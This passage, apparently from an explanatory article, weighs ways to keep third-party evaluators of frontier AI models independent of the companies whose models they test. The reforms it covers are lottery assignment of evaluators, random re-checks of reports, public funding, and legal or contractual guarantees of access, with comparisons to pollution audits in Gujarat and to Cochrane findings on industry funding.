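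If a regulator or a lottery assigned evaluators, companies could no longer choose their own. In the example of the three honest groups, this would reduce the chance of a clean report on a dangerous model from 49% to 20%. Assignment like this was also part of the Gujarat package, but Gujarat had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, whereas very few groups can test the newest models well. A lottery might give a question about biological weapons to experts on software agents, so it would have to draw from separate lists of specialists. Companies would also have to open their systems to people they hadn't chosen and might not trust with secrets.

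Re-checks may be the cheapest change, because few reports would need one. In the calculation of what softening is worth, honesty becomes the better choice once the chance of exposure rises from 5% to 7.5%. Re-checking one report in 20 would be more than enough if re-checks always caught softening, but more than one in ten would need re-checking if they caught only a quarter of softened reports. For comparison, Gujarat's engineers repeated about a fifth of the readings.

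A second evaluator would need the same access as the first and the same version of the model, which a company may have replaced within months. It would also need agreement on what counts as an error. Re-checks therefore suit tests with a clear result, such as whether a model can complete a hacking task, better than broad judgements about risk. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point to TechCrunch, saying that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access.

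Public funding changes who decides on renewal. The Cochrane figures give some support for public funding, since studies without industry money favoured the product less often, though nobody assigned the funding at random. But governments have their own interests. A minister who wants an AI company to build a data centre in her country may not welcome a report that the company's model is dangerous. A public body that tests models by voluntary agreement can lose its access, just as METR can.

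Law can free an evaluator from depending on the company's goodwill. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the AI Office demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, and appoint outside experts to do the work. Where no such law exists, a company could sign a contract guaranteeing an evaluator three years of access regardless of what the evaluator publishes, with exceptions only for leaks and other security breaches. No experiment has tested this, but it would address Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The company would give up almost nothing unless it wanted to remove an evaluator for what it had written.
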